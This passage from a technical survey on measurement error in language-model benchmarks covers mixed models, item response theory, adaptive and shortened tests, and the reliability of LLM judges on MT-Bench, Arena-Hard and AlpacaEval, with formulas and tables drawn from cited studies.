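Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a short multilingual version of MMLU). They analyzed the answers with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

where p is the system's chance of answering correctly. "Generalized linear" refers to the log-odds on the left, which keep p between 0 and 1 however large the ability or difficulty. "Mixed" means that the model treats each system's ability as a fixed unknown number but each question's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and the bell curve that make the observed answers most probable. To estimate accuracy on questions like these, the evaluator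 then averages p over the whole curve instead of over the 198 questions.

NIST compared three ways of computing intervals for this wider target on GPQA Diamond. The usual formula for a simple average gave the widest intervals. Averaging several runs per question narrowed them by reducing run variance, and the mixed model narrowed them further. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

The extra precision comes from the model's assumptions, mainly that question difficulties follow a bell curve. Any 198 questions will have accidental features, such as a cluster of very hard ones, that affect a simple average. The model uses only the mean and spread of the difficulties. The gain in precision depends on the spread. Suppose the difficulties have a standard deviation of 4 on the log-odds scale, other systems' results have already established the difficulty of each question, and a system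 with an average of 50% answers each question many times. The standard error on 198 questions would then fall from 2.8 points to 2.6, as if the test had 19% more questions. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would hardly change.

If the statistical model's assumptions are wrong, the narrow interval may be in the wrong place. For example, questions with a wrong answer key, which every good system would be marked as failing, would form a cluster outside the assumed bell curve of question difficulty. The simple form of the model also assumes that a question is equally hard for all systems of the same ability, which is doubtful for a system trained mainly on chemistry. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and NIST claims the gain in precision only for statistical models that fit well.

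The difficulty estimates also show that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' own labels, such as "hard undergraduate" or "expert", did little to predict difficulty for AI, since median difficulty was nearly the same for all three labels.

The statistical model also separates variance between questions from variance within them. The language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on simple data tables and one on logical fallacies. At the same pass rate, a single run has the same standard error per question on both tasks. But answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run, and the table questions differed more from one another. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the fallacy task, and extra questions more on the table task. *HiBayES* (2025) offers software for a Bayesian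 version of this kind of analysis.

### How much one item tells

Item response theory, which educational testers use to design exams, starts from the same equation and usually adds a second number for each item. This is the discrimination a, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

The formula for an item's information takes two steps. If a system's ability rises by a small amount, its chance of passing rises by a × p × (1 − p) times that amount. The pass/fail result has a variance of p × (1 − p). Squaring the rise per unit of ability and dividing by the variance gives

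information = a² × p × (1 − p)

The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information from all items. If every item has a discrimination of 1, that total is the sum of p × (1 − p), so an item gives the most information when the system has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, as with METR's tasks.

As a system comes close to solving a test, the information vanishes. This is what happens with 100 equally difficult items:

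| Chance on each item | Total information | Standard error of ability | Standard error of score, points | Extra points from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The score's error bar is narrowest at 99%, but as scores approach 99%, the gap between two systems shrinks faster than the error. Stanford AIMS Lab captures this by calculating a reliability for each level of ability, equal to 1 − 1 / (information × variance of the abilities). If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 0.96 in the first row, 0.89 in the second and about zero in the third.

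Discrimination matters even more than difficulty because the formula squares it. When a system has an even chance of answering correctly, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1. Items with a wrong answer key tend to have low discrimination, since stronger systems lose the point for answering correctly.

### Shortened tests

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory to cut MMLU to 100 questions. They used the answers of systems that had already taken the whole test to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it required. They then sorted similar questions into 100 clusters and kept the question nearest the center of each. Each question counts toward the final score in proportion to the size of its cluster. Their best variant also used the fitted model to predict a new system's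 answers to the questions it had not been given.

The result differed from the full MMLU score by about 2 points on average. For a system that scores 65%, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by 3.8 points on average, and reducing that error to 2 points would take about 360 questions. An error of 2 points was good for estimating a score in 2024, but it is too large for ranking systems with close scores.

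Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how well shortened tests rank pairs of systems. They used published results from 366 systems on MMLU and 470 systems on GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. For each shortened test, they looked for the smallest difference between two systems' full-test scores at which the shortened test ranked the better system first at least 80% of the time.

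With 10 questions from MMLU, this gap was 20 points for random selection and 12.5 for the tinyBenchmarks method. Anchor Points, the best method for very short tests, reduced it to about 3 points. With 500 questions, the gap was 2 points for both random selection and the tinyBenchmarks method. Random selection was competitive with every other method tested from about 250 questions onward.

Their criterion is much easier to meet than the usual power requirement. A gap of 0.84 standard errors is enough to rank the better system first 80% of the time, but finding a significant difference 80% of the time requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors. A gap of 2 points by their criterion therefore corresponds to a minimum detectable difference of nearly 7 points.

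Shortened tests are weakest at comparing similar systems, which is where developers most need them. Among 32 systems with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs scored within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no 25-question version could rank those pairs consistently. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not consistently rank the 21% of pairs that scored within 2 points of each other.

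### Adaptive tests

A shortened test gives every system the same items, although the most informative items for a weak system are too easy for a strong one. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) instead chose items for each system during the test. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every item from the results of 102 language models. Every new system starts with the same item. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the system's ability and selects the unused item that is most informative at that level. The next item is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

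Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six language models at 61 to 94 points during their training, using six tests that included MMLU. A good test should show a fairly smooth rise as training proceeds, so they added up the changes between successive measurements and divided by the overall improvement. Lower values mean less noise:

| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
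| Random items, simple average | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen items gave a smoother curve than 500 random ones. The ability estimate alone reduced noise only slightly, but it did more to improve predictions of how a system would rank on a different test of the same skill. With 50 items, the predicted rank was typically off by 15.2 places with the simple average, 11.1 with the ability estimate and random items, and 8.8 with the adaptive test.

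These results partly answer a 2024 criticism by Madaan and colleagues, who wrote of the "false promise" of item response theory because tests shortened with it had become noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for tinyBenchmarks, whose 100 fixed items scored 30.5 on their measure of noise, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. They attribute the extra noise to giving every system the same items.

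Adaptive selection also picked fewer questions with wrong answer keys, an average of 0.01 per 100 MMLU items compared with 0.75 for random selection. However, a smooth curve shows only that a measurement is steady. It can still be inaccurate, because if the estimated difficulties are wrong, neighboring measurements will contain similar errors.

Adaptive tests also lose part of the benefit of a paired comparison. Two systems may answer different items, so the comparison relies on the estimated difficulties to correct for the mismatch. This correction works badly for systems stronger than those used to make the estimates. Items that none of the original 102 language models solved are all assigned the same maximum difficulty. A stronger system soon reaches these items, and the estimates don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

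Researchers have since extended the method. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) adapts it to scores on a continuous scale and stops testing once two systems clearly differ, which takes 32% fewer items than adaptive tests of fixed length. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the procedure of Hofmann and colleagues to safety tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) puts the savings at up to 90% of items but notes that new benchmarks often lack the earlier results needed to estimate difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, even a perfect choice among the 198 questions could not reduce the error much below that of the full set, so adaptive testing mainly suits large collections like MMLU.

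### Leaving out noisy subjects

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether evaluators can improve a test by dropping its noisiest parts. Developers often train small models on different collections of text, then use the best collection to train a large model. A test is useful for this if it ranks the small models in the same order as large models trained on the same collections.

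Heineman and colleagues defined a test's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints of training, with both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often small and large models ranked the same way, with a correlation of 0.79 across tests, but neither quantity predicted this alone.

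They then ranked MMLU's subjects by this ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The top 16 subjects had a higher ratio than all 57 together and agreed with the large models' ranking 2.6 percentage points more often. On AutoBencher, a test whose questions a language model wrote, six subjects outperformed the full test by 5 points.

These gains may be smaller on new models. The study chose the subjects using the same 25 small models it then ranked against the large ones, so the selection could favor subjects that worked well for those models by chance. The measure of noise also omits item-sampling variance, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A test of 16 subjects can therefore be steadier during training and still measure general knowledge less precisely. It also leaves out 41 subjects, so its score doesn't measure the same thing as an MMLU score.

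Heineman and colleagues suggest that noisy subjects may contain more faulty questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 subjects with the most wrong answer keys, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven on average, and of ten or more about 8% of the time.

Changing how answers were scored helped more than dropping questions. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong. In one experiment, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. The method gets more information from each item, but evaluators need access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. It also measures something different from the ability to produce a correct answer.

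### Luck in the choice of items

Wang objects that when results vary widely between runs, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, and an evaluator can't reliably attribute the noise to particular questions. The estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination also contain random error.

Suppose an evaluator has one answer per item from 102 systems. On one item, each of the 51 stronger systems has a 55% chance of success and each of the 51 weaker ones has a 45% chance. The item does distinguish the two groups, but about one time in eight the weaker group will get more right answers, and the evaluator would then discard a good item as faulty. The evaluator can also keep a poor item, because picking the items with the highest estimated discrimination favors those that looked good by luck.

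The objection is strongest for long generated answers. Tests like MMLU often compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. This involves no random choice of words, so run variance is close to zero. Hofmann and colleagues mostly used data of this kind, so their success is weak evidence that adaptive selection would work on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where run variance is about half of the total. An evaluator could average several runs of each system on such a benchmark before estimating the difficulties, but this would take much more compute.

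### Spending a budget on MMLU

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined how to divide a fixed number of calls to a language model among questions, prompts and repeated runs. The method comes from generalizability theory, an approach from educational testing that splits score variance by source and predicts the effect of adding items, graders or repetitions. Messing gave 200 MMLU questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1, with five wordings of the prompt, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination. These 72,000 answers gave the following split:

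| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some questions are harder for all systems | 49.6% |
| Some questions are harder for one system than another | 20.6% |
| Run variance | 19.8% |
| Some questions are sensitive to the wording of the prompt | 7.6% |
| Some wordings suit one system better than another | 1.5% |
| Some wordings are better for all systems | 0.5% |
| Some systems are better overall | 0.5% |

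Messing then simulated three ways to use the same budget. Two plans used a single prompt. One of these asked each question three times, and the other asked each question once, using as many questions as the budget allowed. Both stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions. The third plan followed the predictions from the variance split, which favored adding questions first and then wordings, and it halved the error of standard single-prompt testing. Its 95% intervals were somewhat too wide, containing the true value at least 98% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the single-prompt plans.

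It may seem odd that the wording matters so much when it accounts for only 2% of the variance (0.5% plus 1.5%). The reason is that every question in a run shares the same wording, so adding questions doesn't average out its effect. Messing's variances imply these standard errors for one system's score, as a measure of its accuracy on similar questions with similar wordings:

| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Calls | Standard error, points |
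|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 600 | 5.9 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 600 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 5, one for each question at random | 1 | 200 | 3.6 |

By these figures, the wording adds more error than the choice of questions once a test has more than about 50 questions. Mixing five wordings across the test removes most of the error from wording and requires no extra calls. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from only five wordings and three systems. The real effect of wording could be larger, because Messing had a language model rephrase the original prompt, and such versions are probably more alike than prompts that different people would write.

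### When repeated runs are worth the cost

Messing's result may seem to conflict with the benefit of repeated runs on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. One difference is whether unused questions are available. With a budget of B calls and k runs per question, a test can have B / k questions, so for a given prompt

variance of the average = (k × item-sampling variance + run variance) / B

This is smallest when k is 1, however large the run variance is. If a new question costs no more than a repeat, a new question is always better. MMLU has thousands of questions. AIME has only 30 problems a year and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so once a system has attempted them all, evaluators can only repeat them or write more.

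The share of variance that comes from differences between runs also varies by test. On Messing's questions, it is about 20% of the total, and doing three runs instead of one reduces the standard error from questions and runs by 7%. On SWE-bench Verified, it is typically half of the total, in which case three runs reduce that standard error by 18%.

The benefit of repeated runs also depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate one score or compare two. When two systems answer the same questions with the same prompt, the question difficulty they share and any shared sensitivity to the wording cancel out. In Messing's table, this leaves the 20.6% from questions that are harder for one system than another and the 19.8% from run variance. Run variance is about half of what remains, so three runs again reduce the remaining error by 18%. For the same MMLU answers, repeated runs therefore help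 only a little in estimating a single score but much more in comparing two, which agrees with Wang's finding that run variance usually dominates paired comparisons.

Pairing does not cancel the 1.5% from wordings that suit one system better than another. With a single prompt, that share alone would give the gap between two systems a standard error of about 6.6 points, however many questions they answer and however often. The figure is rough because it comes from only 15 combinations of system and wording. An evaluator who cares only about one official prompt can ignore this error, but a claim that one system knows more than another should hold for other reasonable wordings.

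## MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval: what more items cannot fix when one LLM judge grades

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so evaluators often use an LLM judge to grade the reply instead of an answer key or a software test. To rate an answer, the judge reads the request, the answer and scoring instructions, and returns a number. To make a pairwise comparison, it reads two systems' answers to the same request and picks the better one. A program then averages the ratings or counts the wins.

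MT-Bench has 80 questions on topics such as reasoning and mathematics, each with a follow-up question, and the judge usually rates answers from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 has 805. Both compare each system's answers with those of a fixed reference model and report how often the system wins. Adding prompts reduces item-sampling variance, but with a single judge, part of the random error stays the same no matter how many prompts the evaluator adds.

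### Three errors in a judge's scores

An LLM judge can give the same answer a different score on a second reading, which is the grading variance in the earlier formulas. Judges also differ in strictness, meaning that one scores every system lower than another does. Finally, they can differ over which systems are better, which is system-by-judge disagreement. Suppose two judges rate two systems on a very large number of items, with these averages:

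| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge 2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Judge 2 is stricter by 0.5 points on average, but this doesn't affect the comparison because it lowers both systems' scores equally. The problem is the judges' disagreement about how the systems compare. An evaluator who used only Judge 1 would report a clear lead for A, and more items would only make that result look more certain.

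Grading variance can be large. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models judge each pair of MT-Bench conversations three times, with the same prompt and settings. The paper measures agreement between the three passes with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

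Repeated grading reduces this error. On a test of whether summaries are faithful to their source, agreement with human labels was 1 to 2.5 points higher for the majority verdict from three passes than for a single pass. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off the judges' random choice of words, so that each always gave the same verdict, and concluded that this made them less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, since accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, about as much as it varied between passes.

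Repeated grading does not reduce a judge's strictness or its disagreement with other judges about particular systems, because both recur on every pass. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Averaging repeated gradings made each judge's scores more consistent, but not as accurate as a second human grader's.

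Differences in strictness cancel out only if the same judge grades every system. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judges, each an older and a newer model from the same company, and strictness differed in all five pairs, by up to 133 points. A difference between a new score and one published before the judge was updated may therefore come from the update.

Repeating a judgment under one prompt also can't reveal how much verdicts vary with the wording of the scoring instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, presented each item to a judge four times, twice with each of two equivalent instructions. Across 25 judges, verdicts agreed less between the two wordings than between repeats of the same one. The drop in agreement was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next most sensitive task.

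### Splitting the variance with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Messing used to divide a budget on MMLU, also suits cases where several examiners mark the same students' essays. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to LLM judges, with AI systems in the place of the students. The model writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system + item + judge + system-by-item + system-by-judge + item-by-judge + system-by-item-by-judge + grading error

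The "system" term is what the evaluator wants to measure. The "item" term reflects that some questions get lower scores whichever system answers them, and the "judge" term is how strict each judge is. The combined terms cover exceptions to these patterns. For example, "system-by-item" covers cases where a system does unusually well or badly on a particular question.

When two systems answer the same items and the same judges grade them, subtracting one system's score from the other's removes the item, judge and item-by-judge terms. The terms that involve a system remain, together with the grading error. For one system's average, they add up to

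error variance = system-by-item / items + system-by-judge / judges + system-by-item-by-judge / (items × judges) + grading variance / (items × judges × gradings per answer)

Averaging divides the system-by-judge variance by the number of judges but not by the number of items. If a judge gives a system an extra 0.2 points on every item because of its style, the system's average is also 0.2 points higher, whether it covers 30 items or 30,000. Other judges would have different biases, which tend to cancel when their scores are averaged.

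To estimate the terms separately, Anand had each of nine judges grade every system's answer to every item three times. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompts each. The judges used a scale from 0 to 5 and the same general scoring instructions for samples of 42 items from MT-Bench, 17 from Arena-Hard and 32 from AlpacaEval 2. A fourth set had 30 questions, which Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. The whole study covers about 350,000 judgments.

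When grading variance was being measured, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeat gradings. This would have made every judge seem perfectly consistent, but Anand noticed that the copies had the same identification numbers as the originals.

Anand's published results imply the following variances for MT-Bench. The last column shows what each contributes to the error variance when one judge grades 30 items once:

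| Source | Variance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| System-by-item | 0.286 | 0.0095 |
| System-by-judge | 0.029 | 0.0293 |
| System-by-item-by-judge | 0.267 | 0.0089 |
| Grading variance | 0.12 | 0.0039 |

System-by-judge disagreement is the smallest of the four variances, but it makes up 57% of the error because it is the only one that averaging over 30 items does not reduce. Grading variance makes up about 8%. A judge can therefore be quite inconsistent on single answers, as Haldar and Hockenmaier found, without much effect on a system's average. Variance between runs of the same system is mostly included in the system-by-item term, since each system normally answered each item once.

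### The ceiling for a single judge

With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every error term except system-by-judge disagreement falls to zero, and the reliability formula reduces to

highest reliability with one judge = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

For MT-Bench, the system variance is 0.044, so the ceiling is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60. Anand's minimum detectable difference, which includes no power requirement, is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). Applying the formulas to different designs gives:

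| Items | Judges | Gradings per answer | Smallest significant gap (0–5 scale) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Without limit | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Two judges who each grade 30 items do as well as one judge who grades 1,000. Anand found that the best use of 120 gradings per system on MT-Bench was to have four judges each grade 30 items. This design could detect a gap of 0.39 points between systems, while one judge grading 120 items could detect a gap of 0.52. At every budget tried, it was best to have each judge grade each answer only once.

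Confidence intervals are usually calculated by resampling only the items, which understates the error when one LLM judge grades. On Anand's four sets, this method gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, when the smallest significant gaps with one judge were 0.58 to 1.24. Messing found that such intervals become less trustworthy as the sample grows. Three judges, each using five versions of the prompt, scored thousands of pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. With 100 pairs, intervals based on one judge and one prompt usually contained the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 pairs, a nominal 95% interval contained that average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result from one judge and prompt.

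Whether system-by-judge disagreement counts as error depends on the claim, as it does with the choice of items. If a paper claims only that one particular judge rates a system higher, the disagreement is irrelevant and more items will settle the question. But most papers claim that the system's answers are better, which should hold for other competent judges too, so the disagreement counts as error.

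### Published improvements

Anand searched papers from 2024 to 2026 for improvements measured by an LLM judge and could convert 60 of them to a 0–5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. With one judge and each benchmark's normal number of items, the smallest statistically significant gap was 0.41 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.54 on MT-Bench, 0.61 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on Anand's own set. Requiring 80% power would raise these thresholds to about 0.59–1.77 points.

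Most of the 60 improvements were on other benchmarks, whose random error nobody has measured this way. The fairest comparison uses the 17 improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were smaller than the smallest gap MT-Bench can detect.

The 17 improvements may still be real. The calculation treats the two systems as being as different as any two in Anand's panel, but many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that favors the original model's style probably favors the modified version's too, so part of the disagreement cancels, just as shared difficulty does in a paired comparison. For closely related systems, the smallest significant gap may be well below 0.54.

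Anand also compared pairs of answer sets from the same system, so the true difference was zero. Only 2.5% of these comparisons gave a false alarm, which Anand takes as evidence that the method lacks power but is not prone to false alarms. The check can't rule out false alarms caused by a judge's preferences, because those preferences affect both sets equally. To detect such false alarms, an evaluator would need two different systems known to be equally good.

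### Which judges count

The figures so far come from all nine judges. Three of them were there for special purposes: a deliberately weak model, an older one of the kind that many published papers used, and a second copy of one judge on another provider's servers. Anand regards the other six, all current models, as the better guide to what an evaluator would use today. The results are much more favorable with these six:

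| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine | Judges needed for 0.8, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three gradings per answer. A reliability of 0.8 is a common threshold for acceptable measurement. Three of the four sets can pass it with a single current judge, but MT-Bench falls just short no matter how many questions it has. If the other variances stay the same, MT-Bench's new reliability ceiling implies a smallest significant gap of about 0.39 points with 80 questions, which is still more than twice the median published improvement.

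The six judges come from only two companies, so they may agree with each other more than a wider selection would. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.2 times as much disagreement between model families as within them. A second copy of one model, run on another provider's servers, disagreed very little with the original, so several copies of one model count as roughly one judge.

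Reliability also depends on how much the systems differ. Anand's panel ranged from 2024 models to the current leaders. Among the ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, but 15.7% on Arena-Hard. The panel also counted each model three times, with a different prompt each time. When Anand treated the model as the thing being measured, rather than the combination of model and prompt, MT-Bench's ceiling with nine judges fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

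Adding judges does not remove a preference they all share. Longer answers tended to get higher ratings on the three public benchmarks, and length accounted for 13–17% of the variance between systems. The reliability formula treats that variance as real differences between systems, so a shared preference for long answers inflates the reliability estimate.

### Better scoring instructions

Anand used the same general instructions on every benchmark to make the results comparable. To see how much this mattered, Anand graded MT-Bench again with the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, items, judges and number of gradings, this raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

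Most of the gain came from larger gaps between systems. On a common 0–5 scale, the published figures imply that the spread of the systems' true scores grew by about 40%, while the smallest significant gap fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points. The new instructions did much more to help the judges tell good answers from bad ones than to make them agree with each other.

With these instructions, two judges on 30 items are about as reliable as one judge on 77, with a reliability of 0.75. The exchange rate changes quickly with the target. For one judge who grades each answer once,

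items needed = (system-by-item + system-by-item-by-judge + grading variance) / (allowed error variance − system-by-judge variance)

As the target reliability approaches the ceiling, the allowed error variance approaches the system-by-judge variance, and the number of items needed grows without limit. With one judge, a reliability of 0.75 requires 77 items and 0.78 requires 209, but 0.80 is unreachable because the ceiling is 0.798. Before Anand restricted the data to the systems, items and judges that both sets of instructions had in common, the ceiling was 0.804 and reaching 0.80 required 860 items. Because a drop of 0.006 in the estimated ceiling made a feasible target impossible, estimates of the number of items needed mean little this close to the ceiling.

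At a reliability of 0.75, adding a second judge mainly reduces the number of answers each system must produce. Two judges need only 30 answers per system, but they make at least 60 gradings, not many fewer than the 77 for a single judge.

### Asking which answer is better

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 normally use pairwise comparisons, so Anand tested those too. Four judges compared answers from 12 systems with those of GPT-4o mini on 24 items, seeing each pair in both orders. The ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). The estimate is imprecise because only 11 systems remained in the final analysis, but even the lower end of the interval is above almost every ceiling Anand measured for ratings. Anand concludes that judges agree much more on which of two answers is better than on what score an answer deserves.

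A single judge can miss small differences between systems even when the reliability ceiling is high. The ceiling is high here because the systems' win rates varied widely, from 10% to 87%. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011 in win-rate units, so even with unlimited items the smallest significant gap would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 points. Anand gives 10.1 points for 500 items and 9.8 for 805. By this formula, these gaps are mostly due to using one judge, since 805 items already bring the gap close to its limit, while a second judge would reduce it to 7.1 points. Anand instead attributes them to the limited number of items.

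In the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand found, the median improvement was 7.0 points, and 70% of the improvements were smaller than the smallest gap one judge could detect. Pairwise comparisons, like ratings, can therefore miss differences between systems that are close in quality.

Pairwise comparison also introduces an error that ratings don't have. A system's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when the judge read its answer first than when the judge read it second, which is more than the median published improvement. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove it. Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes the effect but doubles the number of judgments. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

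### Two studies that measure different things

Messing seems to have found the opposite. In an annotation task about political ideology, three judges scored 150 items with both methods, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repetitions:

| Source of variance | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Differences between judges overall | 1.7% | 20.7% |
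| Item-by-judge disagreement | 12.8% | 29.7% |

Judges account for far more of the variance in pairwise comparisons than in ratings. Messing calculated that using one judge instead of three would double the error variance of the average pairwise result but raise that of the average rating by only 23%.

Anand's study treats systems as the thing being measured, and Messing's treats items that way. Anand's formula for comparing systems leaves out overall differences between judges and item-by-judge disagreement, because both cancel when the same judges grade every system on the same items. These are the two terms that grew in Messing's results. Messing's model has no term for system-by-judge disagreement, which limits Anand's comparisons.

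In a pairwise comparison, judges can differ overall in how often they choose the second answer, but not in strictness, because a judge can't give both answers a low score. In Messing's pilot study, the judges picked the second answer about 81% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 92% of the time. Balancing the order lowered the overall figure to 66%. The 20.7% may therefore largely reflect differences in position preference.

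Percentages of total variance can also mislead here, because pairwise comparison removed most of the variance between items, which makes every other share larger even if nothing else changes. If we exclude the variance between items, item-by-judge disagreement fell from 46% of the remaining variance to 34%, while overall differences between judges rose from 6% to 24%.

Anand's analysis suits an evaluator who wants to rank systems, and Messing's suits one who wants to label single answers. For labels, Messing's Chatbot Arena data give a more direct test. With one judge and one prompt, pairwise verdicts matched the human vote slightly more often than ratings did (68.3% against 67.0%). Averaging over three judges and five prompts helped ratings more, raising their agreement to 72.5%, compared with 69.6% for pairwise verdicts.

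### A coefficient that did not describe the judge

Measuring system-by-judge disagreement requires several judges. Some evaluators with only one judge use a statistic such as KR-20, which needs no second judge and no correct labels. KR-20 estimates a test's reliability from how consistently its pass/fail items rank the test-takers. With an LLM judge, the lines of a scoring checklist serve as the items.

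Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether KR-20 measures anything about the judge. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known without error. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. It was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist lines. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

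The low value of 0.52 comes from the answers and the checklist, and is not evidence of a poor judge. The correct verdicts on any two checklist lines had an average correlation of only 0.098, and the Spearman-Brown formula for ten such lines gives 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098), or 0.52. Because this calculation uses only the correct verdicts, a perfect judge would have received the same number.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it again. With usable verdicts on answers to only 13 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.07 to +0.07. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence. They held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, and KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the simulated answers varied more in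 quality.

Zhu criticizes Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) for a similar mistake in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They varied the wording of the prompt, which does provide information about the judge. But they also wrote that a judge with low reliability, which they defined as below 0.7, "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Their coefficient divides the variance in answer quality by that variance plus error, so the same judge could fail on a set of similar answers and pass on a more varied set.

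Comparing a judge's grades with correct labels measures its errors directly. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. If these rates were the same for every system, they would shrink the gaps between systems' scores by about a tenth. Five of the checklist's 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the labels also helped identify where to improve the checklist.

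## AILuminate: grading errors when failures are rare

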